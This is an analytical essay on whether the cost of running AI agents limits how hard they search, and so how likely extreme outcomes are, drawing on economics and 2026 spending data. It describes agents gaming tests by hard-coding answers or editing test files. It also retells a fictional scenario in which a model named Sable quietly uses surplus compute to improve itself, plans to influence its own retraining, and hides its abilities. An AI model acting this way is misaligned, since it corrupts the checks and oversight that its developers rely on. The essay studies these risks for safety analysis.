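# The highest-spending users of AI agents, and how far cost works as a safeguard

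## The argument from cost and the objection to it

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. Running one costs money, and most people stop an agent once the result is good enough. Some people find this reassuring, reasoning that an agent stopped early has little chance to carry a badly chosen goal to a harmful extreme. Others reply that this applies only to ordinary users. A government, a rich firm or an AI company running its own model may have a task so valuable that it will pay for thousands or even millions of times as much work.

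### Agents, tokens and effort

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Companies that sell access to models charge by the token. The list price for outside customers is called the API price, after the application programming interface through which a customer's software calls the model. A chatbot may answer a simple question in a few hundred tokens, but an agent uses far more because it works in a loop. The model reads the task and the record of everything so far, picks an action such as opening a file or running a program, reads the result, and repeats the process.

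Because the agent rereads its record at every step, the cost of a run grows faster than the number of steps. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens to the record and the agent takes 100 steps. It reads 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second, and so on, for a total of about 5 million. At an illustrative $2 per million tokens, that is $10. Twice as many steps would take about 20 million tokens and cost $40. Actual bills rise less steeply, since sellers discount text that the model has just read and many agents shorten their records as they go, but long runs are still expensive.

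Effort is the computation used on one task. It can be measured in tokens, dollars, hours of agent time or the number of agents working in parallel. The deployer is the person or organization that sets the agent to work and pays for it. Some deployers fix a budget in advance, through a spending cap or a subscription with a usage limit, while others watch the bill and stop when they decide they have spent enough. The median deployer is the one in the middle when all deployers are ranked by spending. The tail is the few deployments with by far the highest effort.

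### Why a hard search for a high score is risky

People can seldom specify exactly what they want from an agent, so they give it a proxy, a measurable score such as the number of tests a program passes or the rating a reviewer gives. The proxy usually correlates with the goal, which is why people choose it, but it becomes less reliable when something optimizes hard for it. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target.

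A programming agent that tries to pass tests can at first do so most easily by fixing bugs. If it keeps searching after the easy bugs are gone, it finds other methods, such as writing code that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected answers, or making a small edit to the test file. These score as well as a real fix but are worth nothing to the user. The more plans a search considers, the more likely it is that the highest-scoring one exploits a gap between the score and the goal. Optimization pressure is how strongly a search selects for a high score. How fast the damage grows with this pressure depends on the kind of error in the score as a proxy for the goal.

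Cheating on tests is a nuisance, but the larger fear is about agents capable enough to act on the wider world. Money, computing power and freedom from interruption would help an agent raise almost any score, and a thorough search may find plans for getting them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI would kill everyone. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, a page on the book's website, they describe the danger as in a sense "a problem of the AI trying too hard".

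A maximizer always prefers a higher score, however high its current one. A satisficer, in the economist Herbert Simon's term, accepts anything above a threshold. A satisficer asked for a flight under $400 books the first one it finds, at $390. A maximizer told to get the lowest fare keeps looking past the ordinary discounts until it reaches fraudulent ones. Satisficing offers only limited protection, however, because a satisficer has no reason to seek an extreme plan but can still accept one if it turns up first.

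Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, sets a stricter standard. A goal counts as a task only if the agent cannot keep finding plans that take more effort and that it rates as better. Even a correct goal of this kind would be only a start, because some process inside the agent might still be improving memory efficiency as far as possible.

### The argument from cost

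The argument has no canonical statement. Reconstructed from its parts, it runs like this:

1. More effort costs more money.
2. A deployer stops an agent when further effort is no longer worth its price.
3. That point comes early, so deployed agents search only moderately hard for ways to raise their scores.
4. Extreme outcomes come from very hard search.
5. Deployed agents are therefore unlikely to produce extreme outcomes.

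If this is right, a maximizer on a small budget behaves much like a satisficer. Its restraint comes from an economic bound, a limit on effort that exists only because further effort would cost the payer more than it is worth to them.

Premises 1 and 2 are close to common sense, at least for deployers who watch their bills. Premise 3 is an empirical claim about what tasks are worth and how soon extra effort stops being worthwhile. Premise 4 is open to doubt because a sufficiently capable agent might reach a dangerous plan cheaply. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point about lazy people, who can get much more done with the same effort as they become smarter and better resourced.

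The most developed version of a related argument predates today's agents. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, K. Eric Drexler (2019), an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, described advanced AI as a collection of services, each built to deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". In his account, competing developers pay for model size, training time and every run, so they remove whatever doesn't help with the task. Components made this way would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". Optimizing a system harder also makes it narrower, much as engineers who perfect a race car end up with something that cannot carry a load of passengers.

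Drexler's argument requires that the task be limited in space, time and scope, and that the measure of success count resource use and side effects against the system. He noted that fears of powerful optimization usually involve open-ended objectives and weak resource constraints. His reasoning therefore suits a cost-conscious customer with a well-defined job, but offers little reassurance about customers who no longer track their spending. He also expected the human organizations that use AI services to pursue money and power aggressively, however modest each service might be.

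Rob Wiblin offered a different reassurance based on cost when he interviewed the Oxford researcher Toby Ord on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He suggested that if the first superhuman systems are very expensive to run, the world won't have enough computing power to run as many copies as a takeover would need. This limit comes from a shortage of chips, so it doesn't depend on deployers deciding that more effort is a waste. But it would weaken as running costs fell. Wiblin guessed that the cost of a given level of ability might fall by a little less than a factor of ten each year, and Ord answered that it must eventually stop falling, though nobody knows at what level.

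### The objection

The objection also needs reconstructing:

1. How much effort is worth buying depends on what the task is worth to the deployer and what the deployer pays for computation.
2. For some deployers (AI companies using their own models, governments, rich firms) certain tasks are worth enormous sums.
3. On those tasks the stopping point lies far beyond a moderate search.
4. Agents on those tasks can therefore search hard enough to reach extreme outcomes.
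5. A few such deployments may be enough to cause great harm, however early everyone else stops.

Someone who argues this way denies only premise 3 of the argument from cost, that the stopping point comes early, and denies it only for the highest-spending deployers. They can accept that effort costs money, that deployers stop when more effort no longer pays, and that extreme outcomes come from hard search. Even if the median deployer still stops early, the conclusion about deployed agents in general fails, because what is true of typical deployments need not be true of the largest ones.

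The objection matters more if customers can get better results by spending more. For much of the recent history of AI, extra spending gained them little, because developers improved their models mainly by spending more on training, which benefited every customer. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argued that this has changed. Since OpenAI's o1 model of 2024, developers have also improved results by spending more on inference, the computation that a finished model uses to respond to a request. Ord roughly estimates that ten times as much inference can help about as much as three to ten times as much computation in the main phase of training, though the gains often level off after a few more tenfold increases.

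Training costs the same whatever the model later does, but a deployer can choose how much to spend on inference for a particular problem. Ord's example is spending 1,000 times as much on a hard mathematics problem as on a simpler, more intuitive task. Users with more money can therefore get more capable AI. In the essay that preceded the report, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord borrowed Andy Warhol's observation that a rich American cannot buy a better Coca-Cola than a poor one. Similarly, rich users once could not buy better AI than the version available to everyone for about a dollar a day. OpenAI then began charging ten times as much for the version that used the most inference.

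Ord also considered scaling up inference 100,000-fold for a small number of important tasks, which might let someone operate at the level of a new tier of model. He cautioned in the essay that many techniques of the time hit plateaus, so a GPT-4-level model might waste most of the added computation. In both versions, he also pointed to progress on this problem, noting that OpenAI's o3 had used 10,000 times as much computation as the company's smallest reasoning model.

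In the interview, Ord said he was most worried about spending by a company that decided to put "a million times inference scaling" into important work of its own, or by its home government if it wanted the same. This comes closer to the objection than anything in the report. But Ord was talking about people gaining a secret advantage over other people, which would concern him even if every agent did exactly what its deployer wanted. He supports the economic half of the objection, but the claim that a large budget makes the agent itself more dangerous needs separate support.

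People who press the objection sometimes call the effort of the largest deployers "unbounded." They mean that the limit, though finite because chips, electricity and time all run out, is too high to matter, since the search would find any harmful plan it was going to find before the money was gone. Whether a given budget restrains an agent depends on how much the harmful plan costs to find. A $1,000 cap does nothing against a trick that an agent can discover for $50, while a $10 million budget is a real restraint if the dangerous plan would take $1 billion of searching.

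Yudkowsky and Soares's book contains a fictional case of this kind. A company named Galvanic finishes training a model, Sable, and tests it overnight on famous mathematics problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about prime numbers. As SuperSummary's study guide *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* recounts the chapter, the test uses 200,000 GPUs, the chips that run AI models, for 16 hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, those 3.2 million chip-hours would cost $6.4 million, which a large company could easily justify for a famous result. Sable puts roughly 13,000 parallel lines of thought on the mathematics and uses the rest to gain knowledge and improve its own methods of thinking. It then plans how to influence its next round of training. AI in Context's notes to a video retelling, *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone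 Dies*, include passages from the book in which Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis but holds back to avoid attention.

The run in the story ends on schedule, so its budget is finite, but it is too large to protect anyone. The story also depends on spare capacity, which Drexler thought competition would remove. A deployer buying a cheap translation has good reason to cut waste, but one that wants a historic proof may buy far more computation than it can account for. None of this is evidence that a real model would use the surplus as Sable does. Yudkowsky and Soares present the details as illustrations and only the ending as a prediction.

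This kind of spending is no longer fictional. AI companies have put unreleased models, and in OpenAI's case thousands of agents, onto single problems. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model had settled the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a $1 million prize, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. A month earlier, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described how a staff member had set an unreleased version of its model Claude on the Riemann hypothesis. That attempt failed, though it improved a known result on a related question. These cases don't show that the agents did anything their deployers would have objected to.

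### Running out of money and being disposed to stop

Two agents might each stop after spending $50, one because it has finished its task and has nothing to gain by continuing, the other because it reached its spending cap in the middle of a search. An onlooker might not be able to tell them apart, but if each were given another $50,000, only the second would resume. The deployer's budget was its only restraint, so that restraint disappears when a richer deployer takes over and weakens whenever tokens get cheaper.

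Developers could try to build the restraint into the agent. Drexler proposed giving substantial weight to the cost of computation when they optimize a system, and he added that the weight need not match any market price. A developer could therefore penalize a system heavily for using computation even where computation is cheap for the owner. Such a system would use computation sparingly even when run by a rich company, which an economic bound cannot ensure.

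Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that companies will want such agents, or that the disposition would last. In *Can we just make it lazy?* they argue that AI is a competitive industry and that users don't want lazy responses. Developers could, at significant expense, train an agent on practice problems that penalize it for doing too much. But they expect this to produce a superficial change that would not survive in a system pushed to the point where it could cure cancer. They also argue that even a truly lazy superintelligence might find it easiest to build a harder-working mind and give it the job.

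That is a prediction about systems far more capable than people, and it rests largely on analogies and a general view of how planning works. It applies less to agents that cannot yet build a better replacement for themselves. Such an agent would keep even a shallow habit of stopping when the job is done, including at a company where nobody had set a spending cap.

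## How much effort a task's value justifies

A deployer who pays for an agent by the token has to decide when to stop. Suppose success is worth V dollars to them, the agent succeeds with probability p(n) if it uses n tokens, and each token costs c dollars. The deployer's expected profit is then V·p(n) − c·n. One more token raises the chance of success by p′(n), the slope of p at n, so on average it earns V·p′(n). The deployer gains by continuing while that is more than c, and stops at the n where

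V·p′(n) = c

The graph of p(n) is the task's returns curve. If it flattens quickly, p′(n) soon becomes tiny, and even a very large V can't keep the left side above c for long. A large V justifies much more work when the curve flattens slowly. The deployer's wealth does not appear in the equation. A rich firm outspends a student if success is worth more to the firm, if the firm gets its tokens more cheaply, or if the student can't afford the amount the rule gives.

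### Where the rule comes from

The idea is much older than language models. According to *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012), J. Matheson and the statistician I. J. Good each proposed in 1968 that a program should choose its computations by how much they are likely to improve its decision.

Horvitz (1987), in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, considered a computer monitoring a patient who is struggling to breathe. The longer the program computes, the more precise its estimate of the probability of a certain condition, but the answer loses value while the patient waits. Its net value rises to a peak and then falls, even though the estimate is still getting more precise. Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, called the net gain from further computation the "expected value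 of computation". They wrote that a program should stop computing and act once no amount of further computation has a positive value. Someone buying tokens faces the same trade-off, except that further computation uses up money instead of time.

Hay and colleagues explain that a rule that looks only one step ahead tends to stop too early, because it often takes several computations to change a decision. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, described a program for the board game Othello that valued each step of its search as if it were the last. It soundly beat a standard search program while examining significantly fewer positions, but they showed that the assumption does not hold in general.

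The equation above has the same weakness when returns don't fall steadily. Suppose a proof needs 100 million tokens of groundwork, costing $500, before it has any chance of working, and then has a 50% chance. The first token adds nothing, so a deployer who looks one token ahead never starts. A deployer who compares total value with total cost pays the full $500 if the proof is worth more than $1,000 to them, and otherwise spends nothing.

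### Two returns curves

Two simple formulas show how much the shape of the curve matters. Both assume a price of $5 per million tokens, and all the numbers are illustrative.

On a logarithmic curve, p = a + b·ln n, each doubling of effort adds the same amount to the chance of success. The slope is b/n, so the rule becomes V·b/n = c, or c·n = b·V. Since c·n is total spending, the deployer always spends a fraction b of the task's value. With b = 0.05, a $100 task justifies spending $5, which buys 1 million tokens, and a $10 million task justifies spending $500,000, which buys 100 billion. If the agent has a 20% chance of success with 1 million tokens, it has about a 78% chance with 100 billion.

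On a saturating curve, p = 0.8(1 − e^(−n/k)), the chance of success levels off at 80%. The constant k, here 1 million tokens, sets how fast it levels off. The best n is where V times the slope equals c, which gives n = k·ln(0.8V/(c·k)). Since c·k is $5, the $100 task justifies k·ln 16, or about 2.8 million tokens, and the $10 million task justifies k·ln 1,600,000, or about 14.3 million.

| Returns curve | Value of task | Tokens bought | Spending | Chance of success |
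|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | $100 | 1 million | $5 | 20% |
| Logarithmic | $10 million | 100 billion | $500,000 | 78% |
| Saturating | $100 | 2.8 million | $14 | 75% |
| Saturating | $10 million | 14.3 million | $71 | 80% |

A task worth 100,000 times as much justifies 100,000 times the effort on the logarithmic curve, but only about five times the effort on the saturating one. The objection to the argument from cost assumes that deployers with very valuable tasks will stop only after far more than a moderate search. This holds on the logarithmic curve, but on the saturating curve a deployer with $10 million at stake stops after spending $71. The objection therefore depends on the shape of the returns curve as well as on the existence of rich deployers.

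How much the economic bound will weaken as tokens get cheaper also depends on the curve. If the price fell from $5 to 5 cents per million tokens, a deployer on the logarithmic curve would spend the same money and get 100 times as many tokens. On the saturating curve, they would buy only 4.6 million more tokens, whatever the task was worth.

The logarithmic formula can't hold everywhere, because a probability cannot exceed 100%. With the numbers above, the predicted chance of success reaches that limit at about 8.9 trillion tokens, which cost $44 million. For any task worth more than about $890 million, a deployer who followed the formula would keep buying tokens after success was certain. A real curve has to flatten before it reaches 100%, and once it does, the deployer spends less than 5% of the task's value.

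There is some evidence that the gains from extra effort flatten quickly on some tasks and slowly on others. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a model makes many independent attempts and needs only one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, all m attempts fail with probability (1 − s)^m, which shrinks exponentially as m grows. They confirmed this pattern on individual mathematics problems and on individual prompts meant to get models to answer harmful requests. Progress was much slower across a whole set of problems. The negative logarithm of the average success rate, which is close to the failure rate when failures are rare, fell only as a power of the number of attempts, because the model soon solves the easy problems and a few very hard ones then hold the average back.

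A power law gives a result between the two in the table. If the chance of failure falls in proportion to n^(−β), where n is the amount of effort, the best amount of effort grows as V^(1/(1+β)), where V is the task's value. With β = 0.5, a task worth 100,000 times as much justifies about 2,150 times the effort.

A saturating curve also describes only one way of doing the task. Horvitz compared a method that improves its answer quickly at first with one that is more precise in the long run, and found that the better choice depends on how much harm delay does. A deployer whose agent has stopped improving can look for a method with a higher ceiling. Raising the ceiling from 80% to 90% is worth $10 on the $100 task and $1 million on the $10 million task. Only the deployer with the $10 million task has much reason to pay for a stronger model or a new way of searching, so their total spending could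 go far beyond $71.

### Hard tasks and impossible ones

So far we have assumed that the deployer fixes the amount of effort in advance. Many deployers instead watch the agent and stop paying once it succeeds, so they learn something from each failure about whether the task can be done.

Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model an agent that searches old records for a fact that may not be there. Suppose the fact is in the records with probability r, and that if it is there, each search finds it with probability α. After j failures, the next search succeeds with probability

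r·α·(1 − α)^j / (1 − r + r·(1 − α)^j)

The denominator is the chance that the first j searches all fail. The numerator is the chance that the fact is there, that those searches miss it and that the next one finds it. Each failure makes it more likely that the fact is missing, so the probability that the next search finds it falls toward zero. After some finite number of failures, that probability times the stakes is no more than the cost of a search, and the agent should give up. Wang and colleagues exclude the case r = 1, where the fact is certainly there. In that case failures would not lower the chance of finding it, so a search that was worth trying once would still be worth trying after any number of failures.

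The saturating curve fits this model if its 80% ceiling is the chance that the task is possible at all. A watchful deployer with $100 at stake gives up after about 4.3 million tokens without success, when that chance has fallen to 5%. With $10 million at stake, the deployer gives up after about 15.9 million tokens, when the chance has fallen to one in 2 million. Both limits are a little higher than in the table because a deployer who can stop at success pays for later tokens only if the earlier ones failed.

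These limits are low because the deployer knows how long a possible task should take. Wang and colleagues also assume the odds are known and leave unknown odds to future research. Suppose instead that the task has a 70% chance of being ordinary, with k at 1 million tokens, a 10% chance of being hard, with k at 1 billion, and a 20% chance of being impossible. With $100 at stake, the deployer gives up after about 3.8 million tokens. With $10 million at stake, they have almost ruled out an ordinary task after 15 million tokens, which leaves a one-in-three chance that it is hard and a two-in-three chance that it is impossible. The next million tokens have only about one chance in 3,000 of success, but that chance is worth about $3,300 and the tokens cost $5. It makes sense to continue to about 6.9 billion tokens, at a total cost of about $34,500.

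If the task is impossible, all that money is wasted, even though the deployer made no mistake. The agent has also searched about 1,800 times as long as it would have for $100. Even if the curve for each kind of achievable task flattens quickly, a deployer who doesn't know which kind they have may have reason to pay for a very long search.

Hay and colleagues proved a general limit on such searches. If a deployer stops optimally, the expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information (what getting the full answer for free would be worth) divided by the cost of one computation. Expected spending therefore never exceeds what the answer is worth, although spending on a single run can. In one of their examples, a program simulates an option to learn whether it is better than a known alternative, and the results can keep cancelling out. Very long runs are exponentially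 unlikely, but no fixed number of steps is always enough.

The people running a project may also want it to continue for their own reasons. *The Financing of Innovation* (Bergemann and Hege, 2001) analyzes an entrepreneur who spends an investor's money on a project that may be impossible. Success ends the funding, and researchers who get bad news may withhold it because they are overconfident or want to prolong the search. A team inside an AI company that asks for more computation is in a similar position. In the paper's model, investors anticipate the problem and funding stops earlier than it should, so the result isn't necessarily overspending. The agent may be little help in deciding when to stop, since *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found that tool-using agents seldom stop when their own evidence indicates that a source is useless.

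### Spending against a rival

When several deployers want the same prize, each one's chance of success depends on what the others spend. Economists often study this with Gordon Tullock's model, in which a contender's chance of winning equals their share of total spending. If two contenders spend G₁ and G₂ on a prize worth V to each, the first expects a profit of V·G₁/(G₁ + G₂) − G₁. Another dollar is worth spending until V·G₂/(G₁ + G₂)² = 1. If both contenders follow this rule, they spend the same amount, G, and the equation becomes V/(4G) = 1. Each therefore spends a quarter of the prize's value, and together they spend half of it.

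In *The theory of contests*, Corchón shows that when N equal rivals compete for a prize worth V, each spends (N − 1)V/N². Ten rivals spend 9% of the prize each and 90% in total. More competitors mean more spending overall but less by each, so the largest single budgets come from races between two. A contender also spends most against a rival who values the prize equally. If a prize is worth $10 million to one contender and $1 million to the other, Corchón's formula for unequal contests predicts that the first will spend about $826,000 and the second about $83,000. Against an equal, the first would spend $2.5 million.

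That $2.5 million is five times what the logarithmic curve justified for a $10 million task and 35,000 times what the saturating curve did. But the figure depends on extra spending continuing to improve a contender's odds. In a more general version of the model, the chance of winning depends on each contender's spending raised to a power ε, and equal rivals spend ε times as much as before. With ε = 0.1, each spends $250,000. With ε = 0, effort has no effect on who wins, so they spend nothing. The returns curve still matters, but it now describes how effort affects the chance of beating someone else. On a famous mathematics problem, a company may pay heavily to finish a week earlier, even if a slower search would have found the same proof.

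### Harm to other people

The deployer's rule counts only the deployer's own gains and costs. Let h(n) be the expected harm, in dollars, that n tokens of the agent's work does to everyone else. Counting that harm, the best place to stop is where

V·p′(n) = c + h′(n)

A deployer who does not bear the harm ignores h′(n), the extra harm from one more token. They stop only when V·p′(n) falls to c, so they buy more tokens than is socially optimal. Economists call such harm to others an externality.

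Suppose the harm is $5 per million tokens, the same as the price. For the $10 million task on the logarithmic curve, the social optimum is 50 billion tokens, half of what the deployer buys. On the saturating curve, the social optimum is 13.6 million tokens and the deployer buys 14.3 million, so ignoring the harm makes little difference.

The harm people fear from a very hard search would probably not be spread so evenly. Suppose any search longer than 10 billion tokens carries a one-in-a-million chance of a $1 trillion disaster, for an expected harm of $1 million. On the logarithmic curve, a deployer with a $10 million task can raise the chance of success by 11.5 percentage points by going from 10 billion tokens to 100 billion. That is worth $1.15 million to them and costs $450,000, so they go ahead, gaining about $700,000 while other people lose $1 million on average. The deployer with the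 $100 task stops at 1 million tokens, far below the 10 billion threshold, and on the saturating curve neither deployer comes near it.

Benefits to other people have the opposite effect. A cure or a proof may be worth far more to the world than to whoever pays for it, so a deployer who ignores that benefit may stop too early. Private spending is too high only if the harm to others that the deployer ignores from further effort outweighs the ignored benefit. Rivalry makes this more likely when the winner gains mostly at the loser's expense, because the prize is then worth much more to each contender than to society. Corchón similarly distinguishes contests that produce nothing of value to society, many of which a planner would stop, from contests such as research and development, which the planner might subsidize.

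## How unequally spending on agents is spread

Most companies and most programmers spend little on AI, and a few spend hundreds of times as much. Several organizations published figures in 2026 that give a rough idea of the gap, some for whole companies and others for individual programmers. None measured spending on single tasks, which is what the argument from cost is about.

### Companies

Ramp provides corporate cards and bill-payment software, so it can see what its customers pay AI vendors. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026) covers more than 70,000 US businesses. The median firm spent $11.38 per employee per month (about $137 a year), the top 10% spent $611 (about $7,300 a year) and the top 1% spent $7,449 (about $89,000 a year).

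*TokenBudgeting* (Huang, Brookhart and Patel, 2026) treats the two higher figures as the 90th and 99th percentiles, where the top 10% and the top 1% begin. In a later report, Ramp gave a figure of $7,401 for the top 1%, but the news site TechInformed described it as the median within that group. On that reading, one firm in 200 spends more than $7,401.

Huang and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis consider Ramp's customers far keener on technology than most companies, and estimate that the median Fortune 500 firm spends well below $100 per employee. Besides agents, Ramp's total includes chatbot subscriptions and rented GPUs, according to TechInformed, so a start-up that trains its own models could rank near the top without using agents.

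Spending per employee is also a poor guide to the largest deployments. A ten-person start-up at $7,449 per employee spends about $74,000 a month, while a company with 50,000 employees at the median rate spends about $569,000 and could in principle spend all of it on one task.

Total spending is even more concentrated. PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Get 80% of Revenue From 1% of Customers* reports Ramp's finding that 1% of customers provide 80% of enterprise revenue at each company. But a large bill can come from many small jobs rather than a large deployment. Two customers, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, account for nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue. Both sell programming tools, so their bills combine jobs that many other people started.

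### Individual programmers

Vantage sells software for tracking computing costs. Its *Typical developer spend* (2026) covers spending by 25,944 developers over roughly the first half of August. The median developer spent $23.71. A quarter spent less than $3.63, a quarter more than $112.62 and a tenth more than $336.30. The mean was $149.98, over six times the median, because a few heavy spenders pulled it up.

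Jellyfish, which sells software for measuring the work of engineering teams, has figures for all of May. Mean spending per user was $248, or 3.5 times the median, and the 99th percentile was $2,452, or 35 times the median. In the spring, the heaviest user's monthly bill at times exceeded $12,500, roughly a junior developer's monthly pay in the United States. The median user's spending at a typical company also rose quickly, from about $5 a month in August 2025 to $81 in May 2026.

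Cursor has published data on tokens instead of dollars. Hollick found in *The asymmetry of token consumption* that the top 10% of Cursor's users consumed nearly two-thirds of all tokens over four weeks. The average user in that group therefore consumed about 17 times as much as the average user outside it.

Part of the difference in spending comes from running several agents at once. Hollick found that 86.6% of the most engaged users had started an agent while another was running, and 40.4% had started one while at least two others were running. Among users between the median and the 90th percentile, the figures were 25.2% and 3.1%. Jellyfish found that 84% of its active users never ran more than two agents at a time, and concluded that human attention was the obstacle. If so, many programmers stop adding agents well before money limits them. The limit on attention would weaken as agents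 needed less supervision, even if token prices stayed the same.

All three companies sell AI tools or tools for managing AI use and costs. Their customers probably use AI more than most people, and a seller of cost controls has a commercial interest in alarming figures. Stanford Computer Science's *AI Spend Index* has no ties to vendors, but it relies on companies that volunteer their data. It covers 352 companies with 444,656 developers. The median company spends $356 per developer per month, the mean is $2,570 and the highest figure is $66,635. Because these company averages include each firm's heaviest users, they should be well above what a typical developer spends.

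No single task can cost more than a person's total spending for the period. At least half of Vantage's developers therefore spent no more than $23.71 on any one task in the first half of August. For typical users, the premise that agents stop early looks right. Heavy users' totals are harder to interpret, because someone who spends $2,452 in a month may have run 100 tasks at about $25 each or one very long task.

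These figures largely leave out the deployers who matter most to the objection, AI companies and governments. Ramp's data covers only businesses, and AI companies don't use corporate cards to pay for running their own models.

### Fitting a curve to the Vantage data

Vantage does not report how much of the total its top 1% account for, but an assumption about the shape of the distribution gives an estimate. A common choice for incomes and other very unequal quantities is the lognormal curve, in which the logarithm of spending follows a normal bell curve. It has two parameters, the median and σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm. The 90th percentile of a bell curve lies 1.282 standard deviations above the middle, so

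σ = ln(336.30 / 23.71) / 1.282 ≈ 2.07

Moving up by one standard deviation therefore multiplies spending by e^2.07, or about eight.

A top group's share of spending is Φ(σ − z), where z is the number of standard deviations above the middle at which the group begins, and Φ(x) is the fraction of a standard bell curve below x. The top 1% begins at z = 2.326, so its share is Φ(−0.257), or about 40% of all spending. The top 10% begins at z = 1.282, so its share is Φ(0.788), or about 78%.

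The other figures that Vantage published provide a check. The mean of a lognormal curve is the median times e^(σ²/2).

| | Fitted curve | Vantage's figure |
|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | $5.87 | $3.63 |
| 75th percentile | $95.75 | $112.62 |
| Mean | $202 | $149.98 |

The predicted mean is about a third too high. In a true lognormal distribution, σ is the same between any two percentiles. In Vantage's data, it falls from 2.78 between the 25th percentile and the median to 2.31 between the median and the 75th percentile, and to 1.80 between the 75th and the 90th. Spending is less spread out near the top than the single curve implies, so the curve overstates the largest bills. A curve that uses each σ in its own range, and 1.80 above the 90th percentile, predicts a mean of about $164, with the top 1% accounting for about 31% of spending and the top 10% for about 72%. This mean is still somewhat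 too high, so the real shares are probably a little lower.

We can also use the published figures to calculate the range of possible shares without assuming any curve. Suppose everyone in the bottom 90% spent as much as the percentiles allow, so that a quarter of developers spent $3.63, a quarter $23.71, a quarter $112.62 and the remaining 15% $336.30. Together they would account for $85.44 of the $149.98 mean, leaving 43% of spending for the top 10%. If they all spent as little as the percentiles allow, the top 10% would account for 84%. The same method gives the top 1% a share between 4% and 64%. So Vantage's data shows that spending is concentrated in the top tenth, but the 40% figure for the top 1% depends almost entirely on the assumed curve.

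Jellyfish's data suggests that spending is less concentrated. Its median and 99th percentile give a σ of about 1.53, which would put the top 1% at 21% of spending and the top 10% at 60%. This time the predicted mean is slightly too low, at 3.2 times the median, while the actual mean is 3.5 times the median. Cursor's figure for its top 10%, nearly two-thirds, falls between the shares predicted by the two fitted curves, though it measures tokens, not dollars.

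These curves are of little use for estimating how common the very largest deployments are. They describe the spread of programmers' bills, and a company that puts thousands of agents on one problem is making a different kind of decision from a programmer doing daily work. The curve with σ = 2.07, for example, implies that only one developer in about 5 billion would spend more than $10 million in half a month, which would mean we should expect none.

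### The caps of 2026

Early in the year, some companies encouraged employees to use as many tokens as possible, a practice known as tokenmaxxing. Huang and colleagues describe a dashboard at Meta that ranked the company's 250 heaviest users. Employees used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, of which the top user accounted for about 280 billion. Some employees had agents do research for hours just to climb the ranking. Ramp's customers paid an average of $1.15 per million tokens at the March peak, according to Roytburg's *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (2026). At that price, the top user's tokens would have cost about $322,000.

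The argument from cost doesn't apply here, because the people choosing how much effort to use weren't paying for it, and a high bill improved their ranking. Waste can also be accidental. In *The Pulse*, Gergely quotes the founder of an infrastructure company where one person spent about $10,000 in a week because of a caching mistake.

By the summer, many companies were setting limits. Constantin (2026), in *Tokenminimizing*, lists AT&T, Meta, Uber and Walmart among them, and says Amazon had scrapped its usage leaderboard. According to Huang and colleagues, Uber used up its annual budget for two programming agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, in four months. Uber then set a limit of $1,500 per employee per month.

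In October, Apple lowered its daily cap on AI spending from $300 to $200 for some engineers, and it planned to go as low as $100 for some engineering teams, according to a Bloomberg story carried by Deccan Chronicle (*Apple Cuts Employee Budgets For AI Usage in Move to Reduce Spending*, 2026). *Apple lowers employees' AI spending cap* (Tilo, 2026) adds that some teams may get only $25 a day.

According to The State of AI, Meta told about 6,000 employees in a memo that its internal AI costs were on track to reach billions of dollars in 2026. It planned to limit token use and then introduce more formal budgets in 2027.

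Cox (2026), in *Accenture Tells Employees They Can Now Spend Only $29 on Claude Per Month*, reported on an internal announcement that Accenture would centrally fund only $29 of Claude use per person per month from October 1. Accenture told Forbes that reports of a firm limit were incorrect and that the $29 illustrated one part of its funding approach, in a statement quoted by Waterschoot (2026) in *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment*.

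The terms Cox describes mostly support Accenture's position. An employee who spends more than $29 can charge the excess to a client project or a team, and a Premium plan includes $250 of tokens a week. The headline is therefore misleading, though the change could still stop someone who can't find a project to charge. One employee said they had lost access to Claude altogether.

### Whom the caps bind

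Most people never reach limits as high as Uber's. The curve through Jellyfish's median and 99th percentile puts about 2% of users above $1,500 a month. If those users all cut back to exactly $1,500, total spending would fall by about 17%.

Apple's cap of $200 a day comes to about $4,200 over 21 working days, well above Jellyfish's 99th percentile. Few Apple employees were using all of the earlier $300 allowance, according to a MacRumors report quoted in Slashdot's *Apple Is Putting Employees On an AI Budget* (2026). But a daily cap can interrupt a single long run even when the person's monthly total is modest. A manager at a healthcare company told Gergely that one engineer there had spent $1,400 in a day on a single Claude Code session. Apple's cap would have stopped that session unless someone approved more money, while Uber's would have let it finish if the engineer had spent little else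 that month.

Lower caps affect more people. Huang and colleagues found that some heavy users at an aerospace manufacturer spent their $250 monthly limit in four days. An executive at a finance company told Gergely that employees used up limits of about $100 in three to five working days. The company expected to raise the limits much higher, especially for work critical to the business.

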